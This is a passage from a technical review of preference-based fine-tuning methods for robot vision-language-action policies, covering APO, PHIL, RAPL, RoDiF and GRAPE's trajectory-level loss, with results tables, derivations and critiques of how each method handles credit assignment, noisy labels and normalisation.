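Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with 300 expert demonstrations for four tasks in the simulator RoboMimic, then collected 50 attempts with takeovers per task. They tested each policy in 50 trials per task. For three of the tasks, they also changed the scene by moving an object, recolouring the background or altering the blocks' texture. They retrained the policy on 20 attempts with takeovers from the changed scene plus 20 original demonstrations, and tested it on both the original and changed scenes. The main real-robot task was to fit a square piece onto a stick, with 100 demonstrations, 20 attempts with takeovers and 20 test trials per condition.

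| Method | Simulation, four tasks | Simulation, changed scenes | Original tasks after training on changed scenes | Real robot, usual scene | Real robot, three changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% | 65% | 20% |
| Imitating the corrections (DAgger) | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 65% | 15% |
| DPO with noisy copies as losers | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% | – | – |
| TPO, GRAPE's trajectory loss | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% | 75% | 35% |
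| KTO without the weights in (9) | 43.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% | – | – |
| APO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 85% | 47% |

In simulation, APO's gain over SFT was 7.5 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 5 points. More than half of the gain comes from the coffee-making task, where success rose from 44% to 60%. The reweighting accounts for 4.5 of the 7.5 points, too few to distinguish from chance. The real-robot result is more convincing. Over all four conditions, the SFT policy succeeded in 25 of 80 trials and APO in 45 of 80. On two other real-robot tasks, success rose from 70% to 90% for hanging an object and from 85% to 100% for putting one in place. APO also raised the simulated success of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, from 68% to 76% on the coffee task and from 64% to 74% on stacking.

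For the DPO row, Xia and colleagues created the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predicted actions. The trained policy did worse than the base policy, and they think this is because the noisy actions don't resemble the mistakes a robot really makes. This result is somewhat relevant to *CrossVLA*, where Liu also uses noise to make preference pairs.

They also tried updating the policy after every 20 attempts. Success kept rising, and the operator had to intervene less.

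### True pairs from a takeover

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing pairs by keeping the policy running while the operator has control. In its system, PHIL, the operator sees the gripper's predicted path for the next 1.5 seconds through a headset, overlaid on the real workspace, and takes over if the path looks wrong. Every half second during the takeover, the policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions that the robot does not carry out. This prediction is the loser, and the next 30 actions the robot carries out are the winner. Both start from the same physical state, as the derivation of (5) requires.

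However, PHIL infers rejection from the operator's takeover. It counts every prediction made during the takeover as rejected, except the one displayed when the operator lets go. If the operator holds on for a second too long, PHIL labels good predictions as rejected.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four real tasks, with five correction episodes per policy and 25 test rollouts per condition. Their main comparison gives 70.3% success for a diffusion policy with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections. For a pretrained VLA called X-VLA, the figures are 76.9% and 57.8%. But the operators had the preview only in the PHIL condition, so both the data and the loss changed. An ablation on the diffusion policies with the fewest demonstrations separates the two. These are average success rates over the four tasks:

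| Training | Corrections without preview | Mixture | Corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the corrections | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preference loss | 31% | 12% | 54% |

On corrections made with the preview, the preference loss beats imitation by 14 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 7. On the mixture, it does much worse than on either kind of data alone. One possible cause is that the preference pairs contradict each other. The operator often has to back the arm away from the object after a late takeover but moves it straight towards the object after an early one, sometimes from states that look alike. Imitation trained on the mixture comes within 2 percentage points of the best preference result. Plain imitation may therefore work better when operators intervene inconsistently.

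### Ranking recorded attempts

Ranking videos takes less skill than steering a robot, but it is slow. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The paper's method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), needs only 20.

An ordinary reward model would have to discover from very few labels which parts of the image matter. Tian and colleagues use the labels only to adjust an image encoder $\phi$, a network that turns each video frame into a list of numbers. The user ranks three videos. If $i$ is the best and $k$ the worst, the encoder should place video $j$ closer to $i$ than it places $k$. A Bradley–Terry model expresses this:

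$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}} \qquad (10)$$

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Two videos are close if they show similar things, even when one robot moves faster.

The trained encoder is then used to compute a reward, which is higher the closer an attempt is to a video that the user liked. Tian and colleagues used this reward to rank more rollouts automatically. They produced 200 synthetic rankings from the 20 human ones and trained a diffusion policy on them with DPO.

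Before trying this on hardware, they tested the reward in simulation, using a coded reward function instead of a person to produce the rankings, and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In a task where a robot arm has to push objects together to a goal, the policy succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 simulated rankings and 45% with 25. With an ordinary reward model trained on 150 rankings, the policy succeeded roughly 10% of the time.

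The hardware tests used real rankings. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to hold a bag of chips by the edge without crushing them, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. The original policy had learned each task from 100 demonstrations that mixed several ways of doing it. For each trained policy, the user judged the robot's behaviour good or bad in 15 arrangements of the scene. The table gives the share judged good.

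| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The user directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL raised approval from 0.27 to 0.67 with 20 rankings, and direct labelling did the same with 100. With 45 trials per row, the improvement over the original policy is clear, but a moderate difference between RAPL and direct labelling could go unnoticed.

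The human labels matter. When Tian and colleagues computed the same kind of reward with three encoders that had not learned from the rankings, average approval was between 0.17 and 0.37. This suggests a risk for methods such as *NORA-1.5*, which also score actions by distance in an encoder's output but use no human rankings. The output of such an encoder may reflect that a cup has moved but not where the gripper touched it.

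*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) also learns a reward from preferences, but uses it to fine-tune the diffusion policy by reinforcement learning. The two 2026 methods below train directly on the labelled behaviour, without learning a reward.

### Demonstrating a wanted and an unwanted style

Some preferences are easier to demonstrate than to rank. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) uses 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one for each way of folding a garment. A person first steers the robot through 40 folds in the wanted style. The policy trains on these, and the person then watches it work and takes over to record 20 more. The unwanted examples can come from earlier work, such as demonstrations of a style that another user prefers.

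### When the labels are wrong

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make mistakes mainly when comparing behaviours of similar quality. But people also mislabel clear cases because they are tired, press the wrong key or change their criteria halfway through. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) calls such labels corrupted and assumes that they make up at most a share $\gamma$ of the total, without assuming which labels are wrong.

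Their correction starts from a geometric picture. Each comparison rules out all the policies that would rank the pair the other way. If every label is right, the policy that the person wants survives all these cuts, but a single flipped label eliminates it. RoDiF therefore keeps any policy that agrees with at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the comparisons. In a smooth form suitable for training, with $z_i$ for the gap $\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]$ in comparison $i$ and the scaling constants set to 1, the loss is

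$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(z_i) - (1-\gamma)N\Big) \qquad (11)$$

Each comparison contributes a value $\sigma(z_i)$ between 0 and 1. Once the sum of these values exceeds the threshold $(1-\gamma)N$, the loss flattens and provides little gradient for fitting the remaining comparisons.

The difference from DPO is largest for labels that the policy strongly contradicts. DPO's loss for one pair, $-\log\sigma(z)$, is about 10 at $z = -10$ and 20 at $z = -20$, so a flipped label still affects the policy however strongly the other labels contradict it. A vote is close to 0 at both values, and its slope is about 0.00005 at $z = -10$, compared with 0.25 at $z = 0$. The APO loss (8) has the same S-shape, so it should have some of the same protection against flipped labels.

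Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks that a diffusion policy can solve in more than one way, such as passing obstacles on the left or the right. They designated one way as preferred and measured how often the policy used it.

| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
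| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Standard DPO did about as well as RoDiF when all the labels were right but fell behind as the share of wrong labels grew. On the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues also tried three variants of DPO. CPO stayed between 69% and 71% at all three error rates. SimPO fell from 43% to 9% with 20% of the labels wrong, then rose to 21% with 30% wrong, and IPO followed a similar pattern. More errors should not improve performance, so the results for SimPO and IPO probably vary a good deal between training runs. On the block-pushing task, RoDiF performed well until nearly 45% of the labels were wrong. When more than half were wrong, the policy learned the opposite preference, as the calculation for random errors in the previous section predicts.

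This is good evidence that the method tolerates random flips, but people's errors are unlikely to be so random. The researchers labelled each pair according to which way the robot went, without human annotators, and then inverted a random share of the pairs. They paired every winner with every loser, so 20 winners and 20 losers gave 400 pairs in the obstacle task. With 20% of those pairs flipped, a good trajectory still won about 16 of its 20 comparisons. An annotator who misjudges a trajectory would probably misjudge it in most of its comparisons. Vatsa and colleagues also adjusted $\gamma$ to the known error rate in two of the tasks, which nobody could do with real labels because the error rate would be unknown, although a fixed value of 0.45 worked in the other three.

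### Time, taste and disagreement

Tian and colleagues needed a day for 200 rankings. If that means eight working hours, one ranking takes about two and a half minutes, and the 20 that RAPL needs take under an hour per task. The folding demonstrations last 24 to 29 seconds each, so 120 of them amount to nearly an hour of recorded motion, not counting the time to lay out the garment again. Takeovers yield far more labels per minute of intervention. In PHIL, a five-second takeover can produce about nine pairs. The main burden is attention, because a skilled operator has to watch the whole attempt, including the parts that go well. Xia and Jiang and their colleagues count episodes rather than hours, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

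The labels also differ in what they express. Operators in the takeover studies mostly stepped in because they expected a failure, so their labels are largely about success. The rankings and the folding demonstrations are about taste, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments the original policy could already do the tasks. This difference affects whether human labels are worth their cost. A simulator or a trained classifier can often judge success more cheaply, but a particular user's preference, such as wanting the cup lifted by its handle, has to come from that user.

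When preferences are a matter of taste, the learned policy depends on whose preferences it is trained on. RAPL learns from a single user, who also grades the result. Moletta and colleagues train a separate policy for each folding style. Vatsa and colleagues assume that one correct policy exists and list disagreement between annotators among the causes of corrupted labels. Suppose that 70% of a household's comparisons favour one way of folding shirts and 30% favour another. DPO on these labels settles at a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, a moderate lean towards the majority. RoDiF with $\gamma = 0.3$ can reach its threshold by fitting the majority's labels and ignoring the minority's, because the data do not distinguish a flipped label from a minority taste. Training a separate policy for each person would avoid the conflict, and at RAPL's rate it would take each member of the household a little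 under an hour per task.

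## The trajectory-level preference loss for token-based policies

DPO compares two outputs, but a robot's attempt at a task is a long series of outputs, each followed by a new camera image. GRAPE therefore uses trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), which treats the whole attempt as one behaviour $y$ and applies (5) to it. This requires the log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ of a complete trajectory.

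### From one output to a whole attempt

As before, $x$ is the instruction $\ell$ together with the starting scene. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to and including the observation at step $t$. A policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory of $T$ steps with probability

$$P_\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) \qquad (12)$$

The second product contains the transition probabilities, the chances that each new image follows from what came before. Nobody can compute them for a real kitchen. They do not depend on the policy's weights, however. Once the action is fixed, the next image is equally likely whether the trained policy or the reference policy chose that action. The transition probabilities therefore cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other:

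$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{P_{\pi_\theta}(y \mid x)}{P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)} \qquad (13)$$

Every term on the right is computable from a recording. For OpenVLA each is itself a sum over seven tokens, so an attempt of 100 steps has 700 token log-ratios. Putting (13) into (5) gives the TPO loss:

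$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid o_t^w, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid o_t^w, \ell)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t^l, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t^l, \ell)}\Big]\Big) \qquad (14)$$

Zhang and colleagues derive the same loss in fewer steps. They write the probability of a trajectory as the product of its action probabilities and omit the transition probabilities, which is harmless because those would cancel anyway. They also write the normalising constant as $Z(\zeta)$, a function of the trajectory $\zeta$. Taken literally, that constant would differ between winner and loser and would not cancel. The derivation requires $Z(x)$, which depends only on the instruction and the start.

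Equation (13) conditions the policy on only the current observation, as in OpenVLA. For a policy with memory, $h_t$ would replace $o_t$, and the transitions would still cancel.

The shared start required by (5) is harder to drop. Zhang and colleagues keep it, but *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) restates TPO and requires only that the two trajectories share an instruction. The winning trajectory may then do better partly because its scene was easier, but the loss attributes its whole advantage to the actions.

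### When luck decides the winner

The cancellation in (13) is exact in any environment, but it doesn't imply that minimising (14) leads to the best policy. Equation (3) describes an ideal distribution over behaviours. Applied to whole trajectories, it would raise the probability of every successful attempt, including those that succeeded because a cup happened not to slip. A policy can't do this, because it influences the cup only through its actions.

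Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what holds instead, for language models that solve mathematics problems with the help of a code interpreter. In the notation used here, their result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \rho^*(y) + V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big] \Big) \qquad (15)$$

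where $\rho^*$ is the log-ratio of the ideal policy and $V$ is the value of a situation, meaning the reward, less the KL penalty, that the ideal policy can expect from there on. The value of the start, $V(x)$, plays the part that $\beta \log Z(x)$ played in (4), and it cancels within a pair. The sum at the end measures luck. Each of its terms is the value of the situation that came about minus the value one could have expected after that action.

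For text, the luck term is zero because the next state is the old text plus the new token. *2D-DPO* (2024) and *From r to Q* (2024) derive DPO for that case. A code interpreter also returns the same output for the same code, so Xiong and colleagues can use a loss of the form (14). They stress that this loss is valid only when actions fully determine what follows, and is biased otherwise. They show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the bias is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the luck terms, so each extra step with an uncertain outcome loosens the bound.

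Robots have many such steps. The same closing command can hold a grape or squeeze it out of the gripper.

Suppose, for example, that a policy carries a cup in one of two ways, equally often. The careful way takes 80 steps and always works. The quick way takes 40 steps and works 60% of the time. The labelling rule ranks successes above failures and short successes above long ones, which is roughly what GRAPE's score does through its self-score term. The quick way then beats the careful way in 60% of comparisons. DPO converges where $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of the quick way rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so the policy chooses it 98% of the time and its success rate falls from 80% to 61%.

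The harm comes from combining luck with labels that record which trajectory won but not by how much. In this example, labels based on success alone would be safe, because the careful way would win every comparison between a success and a failure. Even then, it takes many pairs for luck to average out. GRAPE's real-robot data consist of 15 pairs, one for each task, so if gripper slips decide three of them, they affect a fifth of the training set.

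Xiong and colleagues also suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and subtracting the luck term from each comparison. They leave this for future work and note that the method would then look much like reinforcement learning.

### Sums, averages and trajectory length

Equation (14) sums the log-ratios over all steps. Xu and colleagues write TPO with the average instead, dividing each sum by its own $T$, which changes the loss a great deal.

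Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the winning trajectory has 50 steps with a log-ratio of $+0.02$ each, and the losing trajectory has 100 steps with a log-ratio of $-0.01$ each. Summing over steps gives $+1$ and $-1$, a gap of 2, so the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.2}) = 0.598$. Averaging over steps instead gives a gap of $0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03$, so the argument is 0.003 and the loss is 0.692, barely below the 0.693 of an untrained policy. The table also includes a case where every log-ratio is ten times as large.

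| | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Argument of $\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Loss | 0.598 | 0.692 |
| Argument after ten times the change | 2 | 0.03 |
| Loss after ten times the change | 0.127 | 0.678 |

If the winner and loser both have $T$ steps, averaging is the same as summing with $\beta$ divided by $T$. In GRAPE's experiments, the SFT policy took an average of 73 steps per attempt in simulation and 142 on the real robot. At those lengths, an averaged loss with $\beta = 0.1$ would correspond to a summed loss with a $\beta$ of about 0.0014 in simulation and 0.0007 on the robot. If the lengths differ, no choice of $\beta$ makes the two losses agree. With a 50-step winner and a 100-step loser, averaging gives each of the loser's actions half the weight of each of the winner's, while summing weights them equally.

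Only the flattening of $\sigma$ at large arguments makes the loss slow training on a pair once the policy has learned it. An argument of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence in the winner. With $\beta = 0.1$, the summed loss reaches that argument when the sums differ by 30. Over the example's 150 steps, that is 0.2 per step, or a change of about 3% in the probability of each token, so the loss can be nearly minimized while the robot still behaves much as it did before. The averaged loss would need a gap of 30 per step, which no usable policy will ever show, so $\sigma$ never flattens enough to slow training. The averaged loss's small gradients don't slow it either, because AdamW, the optimizer in both GRAPE and *STARE-VLA*, rescales updates by the typical size of the gradient. Training therefore has to be ended some other way. Xu and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, tested every 1,000 and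 reported the best checkpoint.

A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the trajectory length. In *CrossVLA*, Liu also uses 0.1 but sums over the tokens of a single action chunk. The argument in (14) grows with every additional step, so the same $\beta$ restrains the policy far less per action in *CrossVLA* than in (14). The lists of training settings for GRAPE and *STARE-VLA* omit $\beta$, which makes both hard to reproduce exactly.

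When actions determine what follows, the normalising constant cancels over a trajectory of any length. The reward at each step is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus $V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$, so in the sum over steps every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $V(x)$ is left. This contradicts the argument for averaging in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which holds that the constant changes from step to step and therefore can't cancel over a long interaction.

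Shi and colleagues' solution replaces the KL penalty on actions with a penalty on the distribution of situations and actions that the policy visits. The constant $Z$ is then the same in every situation but enters once per step, so a pair of trajectories with 50 and 100 steps leaves 50 copies of $\log Z$ that don't cancel. Dividing by trajectory length removes them, but it also makes a preference a comparison of reward per step instead of total reward. *SDPO* (2025) objects that the normalisation is a heuristic without a rigorous proof, and compares segments of equal length instead.

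This argument also does not lead to the average in *STARE-VLA*. If future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, Shi and colleagues' final loss gives the first action a weight of 1, an action halfway through a weight of one half, and the last action a weight of $1/T$. This weighting is strange for a robot that has to put an object down accurately at the end. With these weights, the example above would have a loss of 0.644.

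The better argument for averaging is practical. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the probability of a language model's answer shrinks exponentially with its length, so ratios of these probabilities are sensitive to small changes per token and to differences in length. Robot trajectories also have hundreds of tokens, and failed ones tend to be longer. Training can therefore reduce a summed loss by slightly lowering the probability of every action late in a long failure, including sensible ones.

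### Which pairs the gradient weights most

Write $z = \beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]$ for the argument of $\sigma$ in (14). The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-z) \Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid o_t^w, \ell) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t^l, \ell) \Big] \qquad (16)$$

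The factor $\sigma(-z)$ sets how strongly a pair affects the policy. It is 0.88 at $z = -2$, where training has moved the policy the wrong way, and 0.12 at $z = 2$. In the example with summed log-ratios, it is 0.45. Pairs therefore get the most weight when the loser has gained probability relative to the winner since training began.

Each pair's weight depends on how the policy has changed since training began, so at the first step all log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Even a pair whose loser is a thousand times more probable than its winner under the SFT policy gets this weight, although the policy most needs correcting there.

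Because the factor $\sigma(-z)$ is one number for the whole pair, a program can first run through the 150 steps of the example to compute $z$, without storing the intermediate results that gradients require, and then process the steps again in small groups while adding up the gradients. Otherwise, a model with 7 billion parameters would have to hold the results for 150 images in memory at once. However, a fumbled grasp and the flawless approach before it receive the same coefficient, a problem that losses on single stages are meant to solve.

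### GRAPE's training loop

In each round of GRAPE, the current policy makes new attempts, and training with (14) on the best and worst of them produces the policy for the next round.

Before the first round, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA for SimplerEnv on 100 successful trajectories (about 2,900 steps) generated with Octo, a smaller robot policy. Both this stage and the preference training use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Liu's version for OpenVLA, these matrices have 34 million parameters, 0.44% of the model. The learning rate for preference training is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, half the rate for SFT. The batch size is 16, and each round makes a single pass through its pairs.

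It is unclear how these settings produce the large change reported. If a batch holds 16 pairs, one pass through the 15 real-robot pairs updates the weights once. The 80 trajectories for SimplerEnv make at most 40 pairs, or three updates, which should barely change a policy at such a low learning rate. The batch size may refer to something smaller than pairs, such as individual time steps. The code would then have to combine the steps of a trajectory across batches to compute (14), and Zhang and colleagues don't describe how.

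The choice of reference policy in later rounds also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues define the reference as the SFT policy and mention no later replacement. Xiong and colleagues compare a fixed reference, which ties every round to the same starting point, with one that is reset to the latest policy after each round. Resetting limits only the change within each round, so optimizing the reward can keep moving the policy away from its starting point. In their mathematics experiments, resetting gave better results on problems like those in training, but they expect a strong tie to the original model to protect its other skills.

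### Results by round

The in-domain SimplerEnv tasks are putting a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket and a spoon on a towel, and stacking a green cube on a yellow one. The first three rows of the table cover these tasks, and the other rows show success on the altered versions.

| | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, in-domain | 28.0% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
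| Object grasped, in-domain | 51.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Successes per grasp, in-domain | 55% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Success, new objects | 32.7% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| Success, new sizes and shapes | 29.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| Success, reworded instructions | 28.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 49.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report success rates for single tasks in steps of 2 percentage points, which suggests 50 trials per task and 200 for the in-domain average. If so, the sampling error of each round's gain is about 5 points. The first round's gain of 15 points is about three times that error, but the second round's gain of 2 points is well within it, and the third round's gain of half a point is one more success in 200 trials. The results are therefore consistent with either slow improvement or none after round one.

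The revised paper adds a baseline that applies DPO to preferences between single steps. It reached 32.0% on the in-domain tasks and 33.7% on average over all four groups, compared with 43.1% for the first round of GRAPE and 29.5% for SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the global view that a trajectory-level comparison provides. A step-level baseline's performance also depends on how each step is labeled, but their description of the baseline doesn't explain how they did this.

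### Why the gains shrink

Zhang and colleagues explain the levelling-off as the policy approaching convergence. That would be convincing if the success rate were 95%, but it is 45.5%, which leaves unclear what the policy is converging to.

The KL penalty is unlikely to be the cause. According to (3), a reward of 1 for success multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a policy's success rate from 28% to above 99.9% in a deterministic environment. $\beta$ would have to be about 1.3 to limit the ideal policy to 45.5%.

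A shortage of useful pairs doesn't explain this either. Five attempts include both a success and a failure with probability $1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the success rate, so pairs are scarce only when a policy succeeds almost always or almost never. The SFT policy's success rates on the four tasks were 20% to 32%, so 67% to 85% of the sets of five should have been mixed. After round one, the success rates were 34% to 48%, which should have raised the share of mixed sets to 87% to 94%.

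The grasping figures are a better clue. In-domain, most of the improvement in round one came from picking up the object more often. The share of grasps that led to a finished task rose from 55% to 61% and then stayed there. Most of the remaining failures happen when the robot carries or places the object, and a label on the whole trajectory barely helps locate the error. The self-score may add to the problem by making later attempts more alike, which would leave fewer differences to rank.

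### Fresh rollouts and fixed datasets

Zhang and colleagues collect new attempts in every round because reinforcement learning tends to work better on a policy's own recent behaviour. The SFT policy grasped the object in 51% of its attempts and the round-one policy in 71%, so a new set of rollouts contains about 40% more attempts at carrying and placing. Training on a fixed dataset would keep penalising missed grasps that the policy now makes less often.

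New rollouts can also reveal mistakes that training introduced. For example, lowering the probability of slow approaches may make the arm knock objects over, which recordings from the SFT policy would not show.

Xiong and colleagues cite many language-model studies in which preference training on fresh samples clearly outperformed training on a fixed set. They also stress that the two behaviours in a pair should differ enough to be informative. Standard ways to ensure this include pairing the best of several samples with the worst, as GRAPE does, and drawing samples from different training checkpoints.

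The evidence for robots is much thinner. GRAPE's experiments don't include a second round of training on the first round's pairs, so the effect of the new data in round two is unknown, and the gain in that round was too small to reveal much anyway. Xu and colleagues used GRAPE to train OpenVLA on a fixed set of SimplerEnv pairs sampled from Octo rather than from the policy being trained. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 41.7% to 43.9%, a gain of 2.2 points, compared with 15 points in GRAPE's own first round. Stale data from another policy could explain the difference, but Xu and colleagues also averaged the log-ratios, trained for far longer and started from a stronger SFT policy.

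## Assigning a preference to stages and single actions

Suppose a robot tries twice to put a cup on a saucer. It reaches for the cup and grasps it equally well both times, but in one attempt it sets the cup on the saucer, and in the other it lets go too far to the left and the cup falls. In (16), every action of the failed attempt has the same negative coefficient, so training also lowers the probability of a good reach and a good grasp. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which actions are responsible for an outcome.

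If the two reaches matched exactly, image for image, their contributions to the gradient would cancel, because training raises the probability of the winner's actions and lowers that of the loser's. Real attempts always differ a little, so training favours one good approach over another for no reason. These errors tend to average out over many pairs, but GRAPE's real-robot dataset has only 15. Task-reward reinforcement learning has the same problem, which *Temporal GRPO* (2026) calls trajectory-level credit aliasing.

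### Cutting an attempt into stages

In *STARE-VLA*, Xu and colleagues propose stage-aware TPO, which compares attempts stage by stage. Hand-written rules divide a pick-and-place attempt into four stages. The reach ends when the gripper touches the object, the grasp when it has lifted the object slightly, and the transport when the object is within a set distance of its goal. Placing succeeds if the robot releases the object and it stays in the goal region. Other tasks have their own stages. Standing a peg on its end, for example, is divided into reach, grasp, lift and upright. The rules use object positions from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate them.

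Each stage $k$ has a cost $C_k$, the average over its steps of a distance that should be small. For reaching and grasping it is the distance from the gripper to the object, and for transport and placing it is the distance from the object to the goal. With $q_k(y)$ for the average log-ratio over the $T_k$ steps of stage $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\hat q_k(y_w) - \hat q_k(y_l)]\big), \qquad \hat q_k(y) = q_k(y) - \lambda\, C_k(y) \qquad (17)$$

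where $K$ is the number of stages and $\lambda$ the weight of the cost.

Xu and colleagues state that a comparison exists at a stage only if the stage before it succeeded, so an attempt that never grasped the cup provides no example of bad placing. Their pseudocode omits this condition and sums over all stages. It also gives each stage the label of the whole attempt, so the good reach in the failed cup attempt is still labelled a loser and (17) still lowers its probability. With these labels, only the cost term could separate the good stages of a failed attempt from the bad one.

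### What the cost term does

The costs come from recorded positions and don't depend on the policy's weights. They therefore have no gradient of their own and only shift the argument of $\sigma$. With $z_k = \beta[q_k(y_w) - q_k(y_l)]$ and the shift $m_k = \beta\lambda[C_k(y_l) - C_k(y_w)]$, the gradient for one stage is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-(z_k + m_k)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[q_k(y_w) - q_k(y_l)\big] \qquad (18)$$

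The costs change only the weight $\sigma(-(z_k+m_k))$ and leave the direction the same. The weight falls when the winner has the lower cost, because $m_k$ is then positive, and rises when the winner has the higher cost.

The following pair of attempts is invented and set at the start of training, when $z_k = 0$ and every weight would be 0.50 without the cost term. The product $\beta\lambda$ is 25 per metre.

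| Stage | Winner's cost | Loser's cost | Shift $m_k$ | Weight in (18) | Weight with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 12 cm | 10 cm | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Grasp | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Place | 1 cm | 5 cm | +1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The placing stage decided the outcome but has the smallest weight, while the reaching stage, where the losing attempt was slightly better, has the largest. Xu and colleagues describe the reverse in their appendix, with the costs acting as margins that direct training towards the stages in which the two attempts differ most.

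*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from the argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and the offset is larger for clearer preferences. A clear pair then keeps a high weight until the gap between its log-ratios exceeds the offset. In the paper's language-model experiments, this helped most when there were few preference pairs, which is the usual situation in robotics. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, whether the rejected action is a near miss or drops a cup. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes both methods as $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards and $\gamma$ is the margin. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applies SimPO to a robot model, pairing the best and worst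 of several outputs for the same observation.

The sign also affects what the policy learns. If the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, the loss for a stage would be smallest where $z_k + m_k$ equals the reward gap. Solving for $z_k$ gives the policy an implicit reward of $r + \beta\lambda C_k$, so higher costs increase the reward. If the labels always rank success above failure, the loss has no finite optimum, and $m_k$ affects only the weights.

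This may matter little in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a difference of 4 cm shifts the argument by 0.004 and the weight by 0.001. But Xu and colleagues don't report $\lambda$, nor do they report a run of stage-aware TPO without costs. It's also unclear from their released description whether the code uses the sign in (17) or the one in the appendix.

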